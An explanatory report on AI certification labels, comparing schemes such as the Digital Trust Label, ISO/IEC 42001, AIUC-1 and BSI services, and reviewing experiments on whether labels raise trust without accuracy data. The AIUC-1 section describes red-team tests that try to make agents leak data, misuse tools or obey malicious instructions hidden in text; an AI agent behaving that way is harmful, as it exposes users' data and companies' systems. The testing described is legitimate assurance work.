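# Certification labels and over-trust in AI systems whose accuracy is not published

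## What does a certification label on an AI system tell its user?

A certification label is a mark that a company may show on a product or service, such as organic food or electrical goods, after someone has checked it against written criteria. Several organisations now offer labels for AI systems, or for digital services that use AI, such as chatbots and insurance software. The criteria mostly concern how the provider protects personal data, secures its systems and organises its work. A system can carry such a label even if its provider publishes nothing about how often its outputs are right.

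A certification label may lead people to trust and follow an AI system more than its performance warrants. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed twelve lay people about the Swiss Digital Trust Label. Some of them thought that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

### From criteria to label

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as an attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. It distinguishes four roles: the applicant seeks the certificate, the assessor examines the evidence, the certifier grants the certificate, and the audience relies on it. One body can hold more than one role. A company that certifies its own product is both applicant and certifier, which creates a conflict of interest.

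The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation in Geneva, launched one such label, the Digital Trust Label, in January 2022. According to the foundation's own account, *Digital Trust Label*, academics, lawyers, data-protection specialists and people from industry advise on the criteria. A company volunteers one of its digital services, and an outside auditor checks the service against each criterion and writes a report. The company has to fix whatever falls short. A separate committee of experts reviews the report and recommends whether to award the label. Foundation staff told the Indian news site ThePrint, for its article *How to trust a digital company with personal data?*, that companies pay the auditors a small fee and that some applicants had failed.

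The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) distinguishes certification from accreditation, which is formal recognition that a certification body works to international standards. Accreditation is voluntary, and a body without it may still be reputable. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, so a company's claim to be "certified by ISO" is incorrect.

The auditor of a Swiss service records a finding for each criterion, but the user gets only a mark and some plain-language information under four headings. According to ThePrint's report, the company may also print the mark on its letterhead and in its annual report, where a reader could easily think it applies to the whole firm.

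### Organisation, process or product

What a label can tell its user depends first on what the auditor examined. Many certificates cover a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation runs its work. The best-known standard of this type is ISO 9001, which covers quality management. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by the International Accreditation Forum and ISO, warns that such a certificate does not mean that the product itself is certified or superior. Customers can expect products that consistently meet their requirements, but these are the requirements stated in the contract or implied by the supplier's advertising or trade custom. If a bank never asks for a particular accuracy, the supplier's quality system has no accuracy target to manage.

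The counterpart for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) classes it as a management-system standard, not a technical specification for individual systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the certificate attests to a documented, audited process for handling AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The certificate can have little connection to a working product. Under the AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" may be a single department, and a new firm may be able to obtain certification before it is fully in business, provided that its procedures exist and are coherent.

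A certificate for a development process relates more directly to the product. It might show that the developers documented their training data or tested each version before release. Outsiders cannot learn these facts however long they use the system, which Cihon and colleagues consider a good reason for certification. But a certificate that testing took place does not show what the results were.

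Product certification covers one system, ideally one version of it. In 2020, Malta's government opened a programme that certifies an AI system for a particular use and requires the applicant to explain how the system handles specified failures. The Digital Trust Label is also a product certification, since the auditor examines a named service. If a label on a specific product doesn't show how accurate the product is, the reason must lie in the label's criteria.

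### The 35 criteria of the Digital Trust Label

The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2023) lists, in four groups, the criteria in force when Scharowski and colleagues did their study.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the provider must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 1–12 | Encrypt data in transit and at rest, enforce a password policy, issue security updates promptly, report serious vulnerabilities and data breaches within 72 hours |
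| Data protection | 13–20 | State why it processes personal data, obtain consent separately for each purpose, limit storage time, give users access to their data |
| Reliability | 21–29 | Keep backups, publish the support period, describe the service's functions, answer complaints |
| Fair user interaction | 30–35 | Avoid discrimination in access and manipulative design, tell users when they are dealing with an algorithm, offer human review of its outputs |

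The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. A provider that meets all these requirements helps its users considerably. The label means they don't have to check for encryption and a proper consent process themselves, which is hard for a layperson.

A user who wants to know whether the system gives right answers would probably look at the third group. Its nine criteria require the provider to make the software version easy to find (21), publish how long it will support the service (22), and prepare for disasters and test its backups (23). The provider must also describe what the service does (24), secure its billing (25), have an adequate delivery system (26), identify itself (27), document its compliance with the law (28) and handle complaints promptly (29). Most of these criteria are about keeping the service running and its customers informed. *Digital Trust Label Certification*,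 by SGS, the inspection company that audits for the label, lists the outside standards that the criteria draw on. The one closest to this group is ISO 22301, on business continuity.

Criterion 24 comes closest to requiring correct outputs, because the service must work in strict accordance with its own description. How much this requires depends on what the description promises. A provider that promises "an automated assessment of your application" keeps that promise even if the assessment is poor. If the provider promised to be right nine times in ten, the auditor could check whether it was.

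Criterion 35, the last on the list and part of fair user interaction, explicitly mentions accuracy. It requires a provider that uses AI to have mechanisms to assess the accuracy of its algorithms, and to let users ask a human representative to review and validate an output. But it sets no minimum performance requirement and does not oblige the provider to publish what it measures. An auditor can therefore tick the criterion after finding that the mechanisms exist, whatever their results.

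### Two meanings of "reliability"

In everyday speech, "reliable" can mean usually right, as with an adviser, or working when needed, as with a telephone line. AI standards use the word in both senses, sometimes under the same definition.

Under one international definition, a thing is reliable if it does what it is supposed to do, without failing, over a stated period and in stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on managing AI risk, adopts this definition and treats reliability as a goal of "overall correctness" in the system's operation. ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for a new technical standard, cites the same definition but says that assessing reliability "does not determine whether an AI output is factually correct". If wrong answers count as failures, a reliable system must mostly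 give right ones, but if only crashes and malfunctions count, a system can be reliable and still give wrong answers. The proposal also cites an earlier ISO/IEC standard under which a reliable AI system provides predictions and decisions "consistently correctly", so the standards bodies have not settled whether reliability includes correctness.

In what follows, "reliability" means how consistently a system's outputs are correct, and "service continuity" means that the service stays available.

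This ambiguity has already reached customers. Magnum Go, an engine that automates life insurance underwriting (the decision whether and on what terms to insure someone), was among the first services to receive the Digital Trust Label. Swiss Re (2022), the reinsurance company that makes it, announced that the label helps assure clients that the underwriting process "is accredited and can be relied upon". "Accredited" is the wrong word for a certified product. "Can be relied upon" is true of the backups and the encryption, but an insurer might well read it as a statement about the underwriting decisions. The criteria set no standard for those decisions, so the label gives no evidence of how well Magnum Go underwrites. The announcement also lists the four groups of criteria and stresses data protection, privacy and security, so a careful reader could work out what the auditor had checked.

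NIST's guidance treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system. Under that guidance, a system that is secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent but inaccurate is undesirable. The 2023 criteria would allow such a system to pass.

### The label since 2023

The foundation revised its list soon afterwards, with generative AI in mind. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), valid from June of that year, has 43 criteria. Providers must now tell users in which contexts the AI might not be reliable (criterion 34), have a policy for reviewing and improving the system's reliability and accuracy (35), and design an interface that does not encourage over-reliance (38). The old requirement to have mechanisms for assessing accuracy remains as criterion 42.

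These changes are improvements. A warning about where a system tends to fail may help a user more than an overall percentage would. "Reliable" in criterion 34 clearly refers to the outputs, so the reliability group now covers both senses of the word. But the revised list still sets no pass mark and doesn't require providers to publish a measured result. A provider could comply by giving a general caution and writing an improvement policy, even if its system stayed mediocre.

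SGS's *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (January 2025) announced that the foundation had transferred the label to SGS, the Swiss testing and certification company that had long been its auditing partner. By then Swisscom, Swiss Post, Cisco and the insurance firm wefox had adopted the label. SGS plans to expand it abroad and promotes it for healthcare, banking, insurance, human resources and education, including services that make automated decisions. In August 2026 SGS's description of the scheme still referred to 35 criteria, so a prospective customer cannot be sure which list an audit would use.

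The transfer also puts the same organisation in charge of the scheme and its audits. Cihon and colleagues saw a moral hazard in a planned Danish label for which one organisation, funded by certification fees, would set the criteria, review applications and carry out audits. SGS has a panel of experts review each audit before it awards the label, which offers some protection, and nothing suggests that its audits have become lax. Stricter auditing would still not ensure that a system is accurate, because none of the 43 criteria sets a required level of accuracy. On accuracy, the auditor checks that the provider assesses it and has a policy for improving it.

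### Two systems with the same label

Suppose two companies sell software that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. On the same 1,000 past loans, system A predicts 950 outcomes correctly and system B predicts 650. Both companies encrypt their data, obtain consent, keep backups and meet every other security and privacy criterion. They also tell applicants that an algorithm is involved, offer human review, and measure accuracy regularly without publishing the figures. Both systems receive the label despite the difference in their accuracy.

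Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a stated task and set of cases. Here the figures are 95% and 65%. Accuracy depends heavily on the set of cases. If 900 of the 1,000 borrowers had repaid, a rule that approved everybody would have been right 90% of the time, well above system B's 65%. The type of error also matters, because refusing a good borrower and approving a bad one harm different people.

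A loan officer's trust in each system is her willingness to depend on it, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Her reliance is what she does, for instance whether she follows a recommendation or overrules it. The two can differ. An officer with forty files on her desk may trust a system very little and still follow it every time.

Suppose the label leads her to expect about nine right answers in ten. In both cases this is blind trust, meaning trust formed without information on performance. Her trust in system B is also over-trust, because it is higher than the system's performance warrants, while her trust in system A is warranted and even a little too low. Since the label and her expectation are the same in both cases, nothing in her state of mind would show which situation she was in. Evidence that labels raise trust therefore doesn't show that they cause over-trust unless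 someone also knows how well the system performs.

Trusting a system too little also leads to avoidable errors. Suppose the officer, working alone, judges 80% of cases correctly, which means 200 errors per 1,000 loans. Always following system B would raise that to 350. Always ignoring system A would leave it at 200, when following it would have reduced it to 50. Either way, she makes 150 more errors than necessary. She would do best with appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. That is harder than choosing a general level of trust, but knowing the system's accuracy and where its errors fall would help.

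She can't easily find this out herself, because loans take years to go bad and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Cihon and colleagues use the term "credence attributes" for qualities, such as fairness, privacy and safety, that outsiders can identify only through many observations or at great cost. They consider certification especially well suited to these qualities. Accuracy in lending fits the description just as well, and a certifier with access to enough settled loans could measure it.

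## Which certification schemes test how well an AI system performs?

The Digital Trust Label requires a provider to assess its system's accuracy but sets no minimum. In some newer schemes, an outside tester runs the AI system and records its errors. Others look only at how the company manages its work. It is hard to tell from a scheme's name which kind it is. Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, launched its "AI Trust Mark" without any testing of the AI model, while the British Standards Institution grants a "Mark of Trust" after checking a model's performance figures.

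The table compares voluntary schemes available or in preparation in late 2026. The schemes differ in what the assessor examines, whether anyone tests the system's outputs, whether there is a pass mark, and whether the public can see the results. "Not stated" means that the descriptions discussed below don't give the answer, though a scheme's full criteria may. The British BSI is the British Standards Institution, which sells certification, and the German BSI is Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

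| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Tests of outputs | Pass mark for performance | Publication of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | None by the certifier | None | No performance results to publish |
| Nemko's AI Trust Mark | The process behind a product | None at launch | None at launch | No performance results at launch |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | A product's transparency, accountability, bias and privacy | Not stated; accuracy is not one of the four areas | Not stated | Not stated |
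| Alliance for Audited Media's Ethical AI Certification | How a media company uses AI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AIQA Certified Product Seal | How the AI in a product "is run" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| German BSI's A5 (draft) | AI systems, against general baseline criteria | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Yes, mostly simulated attacks | No maximum rate in the control on invented statements | Report goes to the certificate holder |
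| British BSI's AI Performance | A model, its data and its maker's claims | Yes, or a review of recorded results | The maker's own claims | Letter and report go to the client |
| British BSI's language-model assessment | A language model as the client has adapted it | Yes | "Measurable criteria", no figure stated | Not stated |
| British BSI's AI Risk Management assessment | How a company handles a product's risks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
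| TÜV AUSTRIA's Trusted AI | An AI application | TÜV AUSTRIA calls for tests on independent data | Not stated | Not stated |
| Singapore's AI Verify | A company's own system and processes | Yes, by the company itself | None | The company decides |

None of these descriptions gives a minimum accuracy or mentions a duty to publish results. A label without an accuracy figure may therefore be on a system that no outsider has tested, or on one that an outsider tested for a private report. Finding out which is useful because a buyer can ask to see a private report, but without an outside test the only figures to ask for are the company's own.

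### Certificates for how a company works

The annex of ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, has 38 controls, according to *AI Governance and Assurance*, a webinar for the British BSI (Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati, 2026). One of them concerns the verification and validation of AI systems. An auditor can check that the company planned its tests, ran them and kept the records, but the company chooses what to measure and what result is good enough. The webinar describes the British BSI's separate service for verifying performance as complementary to ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which suggests that the certification doesn't cover performance.

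Nemko's mark is more surprising because it applies to products, yet *AI Trust Mark* (2025), a set of Nemko slides presented in June of that year, limits the certification to the process behind the product. The slides exclude direct tests of the model, such as those for bias, performance and explainability, but only "initially", so Nemko could add them later. On its public web page for the mark, Nemko promises a "holistic assessment of both trustworthiness and quality". Both statements can be true if "quality" means the quality of the process, but few buyers would guess that. Nemko also sells bias and robustness tests, which it lists separately from the mark.

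CertifAIEd is the ethics certification of IEEE, an international association of engineers that also writes technical standards. It covers both products and people. The four areas IEEE names are transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, which do not include accuracy. The bias area is meant to prevent unfair or harmful outputs, so an assessor may well look at outputs, for example by comparing the error rates for men and women. But that comparison would show no difference for a system that is wrong 30% of the time for both.

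The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), best known for auditing newspaper circulation in North America, certifies how media companies use AI. The summary of *AAM's Ethical AI Certification* refers to "transparency, accountability and ethical best practices". These are mainly qualities of the publisher. A newspaper could tell its readers about every use of AI and make an editor answerable for each article, and still use a tool that summarises court judgments badly. The editor might catch the mistakes, but that wouldn't make the tool more accurate.

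On 5 November 2026 AIQA Global, a Chicago firm that rates how companies govern their use of AI, launched a "Certified Product Seal". The title of the announcement, AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026), suggests that the seal covers how a company runs the AI in its product. That would fit the AIQ score the firm introduced in April, which, according to AIQA Global (2026), rates how well organisations "manage, govern, and protect" their use of AI. The method has 250 factors and draws on NIST's risk framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. A score can show finer differences than a seal, which a product either has or lacks. But the AIQ score measures governance, so two firms with the same score could sell systems of very different accuracy.

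The German BSI's A5 (AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture), still a draft, will give auditors criteria for AI systems and a method for applying them. *A5* (2026), by the security consultancy usd, describes the first set of criteria as a baseline that is independent of technology and application. The public could comment on it until 31 August 2026. Such a baseline can hardly contain an accuracy threshold, because no single figure would suit both a spam filter and a tumour detector. It could still require every provider to set a threshold for its own task and test against it. The BSI's earlier *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* lists "performance and functionality" among its areas, alongside security, data quality and bias.

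### Attacking an AI agent to certify it

AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as answering customers or changing a booking, often with access to a company's internal systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Unlike the management-system certificates, it includes tests of what the agent does.

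The voice-AI company ElevenLabs holds the AIUC-1 certificate and has described the certification process in an article by Limebear, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. According to the article, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. The company first closes the gaps in its policies and safeguards. AIUC then attacks the live system, trying to make the agent leak data, misuse its tools, obey malicious instructions hidden in text, or make false statements. An outside auditor examines all the evidence, including the test results. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

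According to Schellman, an audit firm for AIUC-1, AIUC runs the technical tests and the auditor judges whether the evidence meets the standard. Sensiba, another audit firm, sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The British BSI is also an auditor for the scheme, but according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, it audits only operational controls, meaning policies, processes and governance. If a company mentions the British BSI alongside its AIUC-1 certificate, that doesn't mean the British BSI tested the agent.

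The control closest to accuracy concerns hallucinations, which are invented statements that a language model presents as fact. According to *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, myctrl.tools' online copy of the control, companies whose agents produce text or speech must have outside experts evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months. The report must describe the method and findings, and track fixes with deadlines. As worded, the control sets no maximum rate, so an agent that invents something in one answer out of ten could satisfy it as well as one that does so in one out of a hundred, provided that the company documents the failures and works on them. AIUC may apply a limit in its own tests, but a customer can't infer one from the control.

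An agent can also be wrong without hallucinating. It can misunderstand the question, quote a real but outdated refund policy, or fail to find an answer that is in its documents. And because AIUC models its simulations on past AI incidents and uses them to provoke failures, an agent's pass rate doesn't measure how often it answers ordinary questions correctly.

The company that pays for the certification gets a badge for its marketing and a full breakdown of the results, including pass and fail rates for the risk categories. Limebear's article gives the number of tests AIUC ran, which was large, but not the agents' pass rates.

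The most detailed criticism of AIUC-1 is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Zeltser. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. The vendor also picks its own auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would have to pay for losses that certified agents cause. This is a fair answer for failures that lead to insurance claims, such as a large data leak, but a weaker one for everyday wrong answers, which annoy or mislead customers one at a time and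 may never cost the insurer anything.

Despite these doubts, Zeltser regards an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. He advises buyers to find out which model versions and tools the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

### Checking a maker's own figures

The British BSI's AI Performance service comes closer to testing accuracy in the ordinary sense. Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati describe how it works. The client sends its model, a dataset and the performance figures it has measured. The British BSI runs its own tests, using measures from ISO/IEC standards, and compares the results with the client's figures. It then sends the client a confirmation letter and a report. The service covers systems that sort cases into classes, find objects in images or identify people, among others.

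A system has to meet its maker's own claims. The British BSI's *AI Performance* describes the service as verifying that a system "meets the performance, bias and robustness claims made by the manufacturer", and it states no minimum. If one maker claims that its program finds 95% of diseased eyes in retinal scans and another claims 70%, the British BSI can confirm both claims, provided both makers measured honestly. This protects a buyer who has the two figures against exaggeration, but a buyer who sees only that each product has a confirmation letter can't tell which is better.

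The result also depends on the dataset, which the client supplies. Britain's BSI reviews whether the dataset is suitable, but the client has an interest in choosing cases that its system handles well. Some clients may send a file of finished predictions instead of the model. The tester can then recalculate the accuracy but cannot watch the model produce the predictions.

Some assessments resemble an audit more than a test. The consultancy iVolution sells an "AI board member", software that supplies company boards with information for their decisions. To verify iVolution's figures, the British BSI reviewed evidence, held interviews and checked how the company had recorded its results. BSI wrote in its case study that it had verified "key performance metrics", but it didn't name the metrics or give their values, so directors can't tell from the case study how well the software performs.

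The same thing happened with Corsight, whose facial-recognition software police forces use. An earlier version of the British BSI's service confirmed Corsight's figures for biometric identification. The service verifies "the accurate reporting of AI performance metrics", according to Sims in *Corsight AI undergoes AI testing service with British Standards Institution*. Corsight has since received the Mark of Trust. Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body* took this to mean that the technology had met "defined benchmarks" for performance, accountability and governance. "Benchmarks" suggests that every system must meet the same standard, but the British BSI does not describe the service that way. Neither article gives an error rate, though the public would probably most want to know the rate of false matches, since a false match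 may lead police to stop the wrong person.

In October 2026 the British BSI added three AI assurance schemes, according to *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026). The scheme for high-risk biometric systems falls under EU law and can lead to a CE marking. The risk management scheme examines how a company identifies and controls the risks of an AI product, according to the British BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A company could do this carefully even if the product performs poorly.

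The third addition tests language models. The British BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* states that the test applies to a model as the client has adapted it. An insurer, for instance, might give a general model instructions and connect it to policy documents. Testing the adapted model is right because the customer's answers come from the whole system, and a strong model can do badly with poor documents. The British BSI promises to evaluate the outputs "against defined, measurable criteria", but does not say what score is sufficient or whether anyone except the client will see it.

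TÜV AUSTRIA, an Austrian testing and certification group, puts more weight on where the test data come from. In its article *AI is not a sure-fire success* (2026), the managing directors of its Trusted AI business insist that performance tests need independent and representative data. Independent data prevent a developer from tuning its system to the test cases or leaving out the hard ones. The article doesn't give a pass mark or a rule on disclosure.

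AI Verify, which Singapore's government introduced in 2022, is a testing framework with free software that a developer can run on its own system. The software includes tests of fairness, robustness and explainability, and the developer also answers a checklist about its processes. The developer then gets a report that it can share or keep private. AI Verify is not strictly a certification scheme, because it has no pass mark and no certifier attests to the result.

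### Results that anyone can read

Test results can be published, but the clearest example comes from outside certification. Germany's federal printing company, Bundesdruckerei, runs MÖVE, a public comparison of more than 40 language models that helps public authorities choose one. Officials can show or hide individual criteria, and the website recalculates the overall score. MÖVE doesn't award a certificate or set a pass mark, so each authority has to decide what is good enough.

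However, MÖVE tests models in general, not the services that authorities build with them. If a town set up a chatbot for questions about building permits, MÖVE's scores could help it choose the model. The British BSI's assessment could measure how well the finished chatbot answers, but the town might not publish the report. Residents would then have a public score for the model but no figure for the chatbot itself.

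Publishing an overall error rate, with a description of the task and the number of cases, doesn't reveal the test questions or the details of successful attacks. There are good reasons to keep those private, because developers could train their systems on the questions and other attackers could use the details.

Scheme designers may soon have common guidance on such choices. DIN, Germany's standards institute, lists a draft international standard, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), on how to develop certification and other assessment schemes for AI. Its public enquiry ran until 3 November 2026.

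### What certificate holders tell their customers

Most customers see only the certified company's description of its certificate, not the scheme's criteria. Companies with the same certificate can describe it very differently.

The software company UiPath and the customer-service company Intercom both hold AIUC-1. UiPath's security chief, quoted in IT Brief New Zealand, called it independent validation that the company's agents "are built to protect their data, stay within approved boundaries" and resist attacks. AIUC does test for those things. Intercom told its customers that the certificate validates its systems as "safe, resilient, and enterprise-ready". "Resilient" reasonably summarizes the attack tests, but "enterprise-ready" is vaguer, and a manager could easily take it to mean that the agent answers customers' questions well. The next sentence of Intercom's announcement is more exact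 and mentions regular testing and strong safeguards.

The broadest claim concerns ISO/IEC 42001. In a webinar, Moshayedi and Gumusbas Donida Labati showed a slide of comments from the British BSI's clients. Axis Bank said certification "reinforces our commitment to embedding responsible AI practices across the organization", which is accurate for a management-system certificate. The quality manager of Tonic Easy Medical, whose software gives guidance to doctors, went much further and took the certificate to mean that doctors can count on the software for "reliable, accurate, and transparent" advice. An audit of the company's management system doesn't measure whether the guidance is accurate, though it may well be. A doctor who took the comment at face value would be relying on a test that was not part of the certification. The British BSI's choice of this comment is odd, since the same webinar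 later advertised a separate service for verifying performance.

The City of Vienna was more careful in describing its IEEE certificate. Its deputy director general, Peter Weinelt, said the city had its program "ethically certified" because data security and data protection had to come first when using AI. He made no claim about how often the program is right.

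## Do certification labels make people trust AI systems more?

Companies display certification labels hoping that customers will trust the labelled system more. In several experiments, people trusted labelled systems more and thought them more competent, although they had seen no evidence of the systems' performance. Other researchers tested similar labels and found no general effect.

### The Swiss survey

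Scharowski and colleagues applied a real label, the Digital Trust Label, to imaginary AI systems. They first interviewed twelve people for 60 to 90 minutes each. The ten women and two men were aged 23 to 66 and included a waitress, a bike messenger, a retired teacher and five students. All had heard of AI, but none worked with it.

The interviewees worried mostly about their data, such as where a company would store it and who else might get it. They thought a label could reassure them about this. But they wouldn't learn from it how well a system performed, and one of them suggested adding a criterion that the AI had been "99% correct and always had the right answers, rather than 80%". Interviewees said they needed such figures to decide when to trust an AI and when to question it, which was the reason for the warning about "blind trust".

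The researchers also asked whether the label's criteria matched what the interviewees had in mind. Eleven of the twelve said the security criteria did, eight said the reliability criteria did, and only two said the criteria for fair user interaction did.

For the survey, a market research agency recruited a sample that matched the Swiss census on age and gender. After the researchers removed careless respondents, 302 people remained. Each chose one high-stakes scenario (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes scenario (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then explained the label, told participants that the same AI had received it, and asked for both ratings again.

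Average trust rose by 9.12 points in the high-stakes scenarios, from 49.37 to 58.49, and by 6.57 points in the low-stakes ones, from 66.72 to 73.29. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.41 points in the high-stakes scenarios and 4.60 in the low-stakes ones. These are small to medium effects, and people's reactions varied widely. The standard deviation of the change in high-stakes trust was 17.92, about twice the average change. The label made a particularly large difference in hiring, where willingness to use the AI rose from 36 to 64 among the 66 people who chose that scenario. For price comparison, it rose from 75 to 80.

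Of the 302 participants, 214 said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if it had a label, but only 167 (55.3%) agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. So at least 47 people said they would be more likely to accept a labeled AI's decision but did not agree that the label addressed their concerns. The interviews suggest that accuracy was one of the concerns the label did not address.

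Scharowski and colleagues recommended that labels either include performance indicators among their criteria or appear with such indicators. They also pointed out that a missing label is hard to interpret, because the system may have failed an audit or never had one.

The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owned the label at the time, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the representative sample. The researchers state that they designed and analysed the study independently, and they published their data and code. The funding is probably not a serious problem, because a label's owner is unlikely to have wanted the study's warning about blind trust.

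The survey's design is a bigger limitation. Participants rated the same AI before and after hearing about the label, so they could easily guess that the researchers expected the second rating to be higher. No group rated the AI twice without hearing about a label, so nobody knows how much of the 9-point rise came from the label. Scharowski and colleagues suggested that later studies compare separate groups.

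### Ratings of competence

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested this in three experiments. They invented an AI system called MyJob, which decides whether to invite a job applicant to an interview, and a label for "trustworthy AI". Participants who saw the label also read that a foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system against criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. That group wants AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, so its criteria have some bearing on how well a system works. But the participants saw no test results or error rate.

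Participants then rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Five statements, such as "MyJob is competent," measured cognitive trust, which is a judgment of the system's ability. Six others, such as "MyJob cares about my well-being," measured affective trust, which concerns goodwill and integrity. Three more measured whether participants intended to use such systems.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 128 participants through social media and direct messages. Those who saw the label gave higher ratings on all three measures, by 0.95 points for cognitive trust, 0.84 for affective trust and 1.10 for intention to use.

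The second experiment, with 232 people recruited in the same way, repeated the first and added a more detailed label that listed the expert group's seven requirements. The detailed label raised cognitive trust by 2.63 points and the simple one by 2.06. The simple label's effect was more than twice the 0.95 points measured in the first experiment, although the system, the label and the recruitment method were the same. Labels raised trust in both experiments, but neither experiment gives a good estimate of how much a label would raise trust among other people. The participants were about 28 years old on average, most lived in Germany, and many were students.

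Glaum reported two similar experiments in her 2024 master's dissertation, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which de Almeida supervised. Her participants considered transparency the most important requirement on the detailed label.

In the third and most informative experiment, the researchers recruited 846 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The sample roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant rated two AI systems, one after the other. One group saw the detailed label on the first system and no label on the second, and the other group saw no labels. The table gives the average ratings.

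| Measure (1 to 7) | First system, with label | First system, without label | Second system, after a labelled one | Second system, after an unlabelled one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive trust | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Affective trust | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

The label raised cognitive trust in the first system by 0.79 points, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Half the participants rated high-stakes systems, for job and university applications, and the other half rated systems that recommend music and series. The label had about the same effect for both kinds of system, unlike in the Swiss survey.

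Seeing a label on the first system also lowered people's trust in the second, which never had one. They rated it 0.29 points lower for cognitive trust than people who had seen no label, and were less inclined to use it. The difference in affective trust was small enough to be due to chance. A provider that never applied for certification, or is still waiting for its audit, could therefore lose trust even if its system is more accurate.

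However, the researchers told participants that an unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", which few companies would announce about their own product. Part of the 0.79-point gap may therefore reflect a lower opinion of the unlabelled system rather than a higher opinion of the labelled one. This doesn't explain the results of the first two experiments, in which the comparison group simply saw no label.

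The statement about competence matters most for over-trust. Someone who learns that experts have checked a system against ethical principles has a reason to expect fairer treatment or better protection of their data. But a competent hiring system is one that is good at picking suitable applicants, and the participants had no measurements of that. Their higher trust was therefore blind, whether or not a real MyJob would have deserved it. De Almeida and colleagues see the result as a success because they think such labels are designed to signal competence and reliability. Their interpretation would be right if certifiers tested for competence, but many existing schemes don't.

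It is less clear that participants drew any definite conclusion about accuracy. The published averages combine all five statements about ability, so they don't show how much the competence rating alone changed. In the third experiment, affective trust also rose at least as much as cognitive trust, even though nobody had given participants a reason to believe that a program for sorting applications cares about their well-being. They may simply have formed a better impression of the system and rated everything higher, including its competence.

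### Experiments without a general effect

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study, meaning the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. Seals generally made no difference to how much participants trusted an AI system, but trust did increase among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

They also found that participants most wanted seals for verification, although participants understood these least. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a certain property for every possible input. According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), people in the earlier study considered a verification seal relevant to an AI's performance and more important than seals for transparency or training data. The Swiss interviewees also wanted to know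 whether the system gets things right.

Tausch and colleagues then tested both kinds of assurance. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser at an online bank invest some of it. One group got FinBot, an AI adviser, with no information about its quality. A second group got FinBot with a certificate from TÜV, a German certifier best known for inspecting cars, and a third got it with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The last group got a certified human adviser.

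The certificate did not raise trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.06 for the certified FinBot and 3.16 for the one without assurance. With about 130 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small increase, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as the increase in de Almeida's third experiment. People entrusted an average of €54,454 to the certified FinBot and €51,673 to the one without assurance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median was €50,000 in both groups.

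At the end of the study, the researchers told half the participants that the investment had gained 10% a year and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. This changed participants' trust far more than the certificate or the proof had. The result of one investment is evidence about performance, though it is poor evidence of an adviser's skill.

A third null result comes second-hand, from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, in which the AI consultancy OwnYourAI summarises a study of 436 people. According to the summary, a newly invented seal on a breakfast recommender left trust practically unchanged, at 3.86 with the seal and 3.89 without it.

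### The certifier's name

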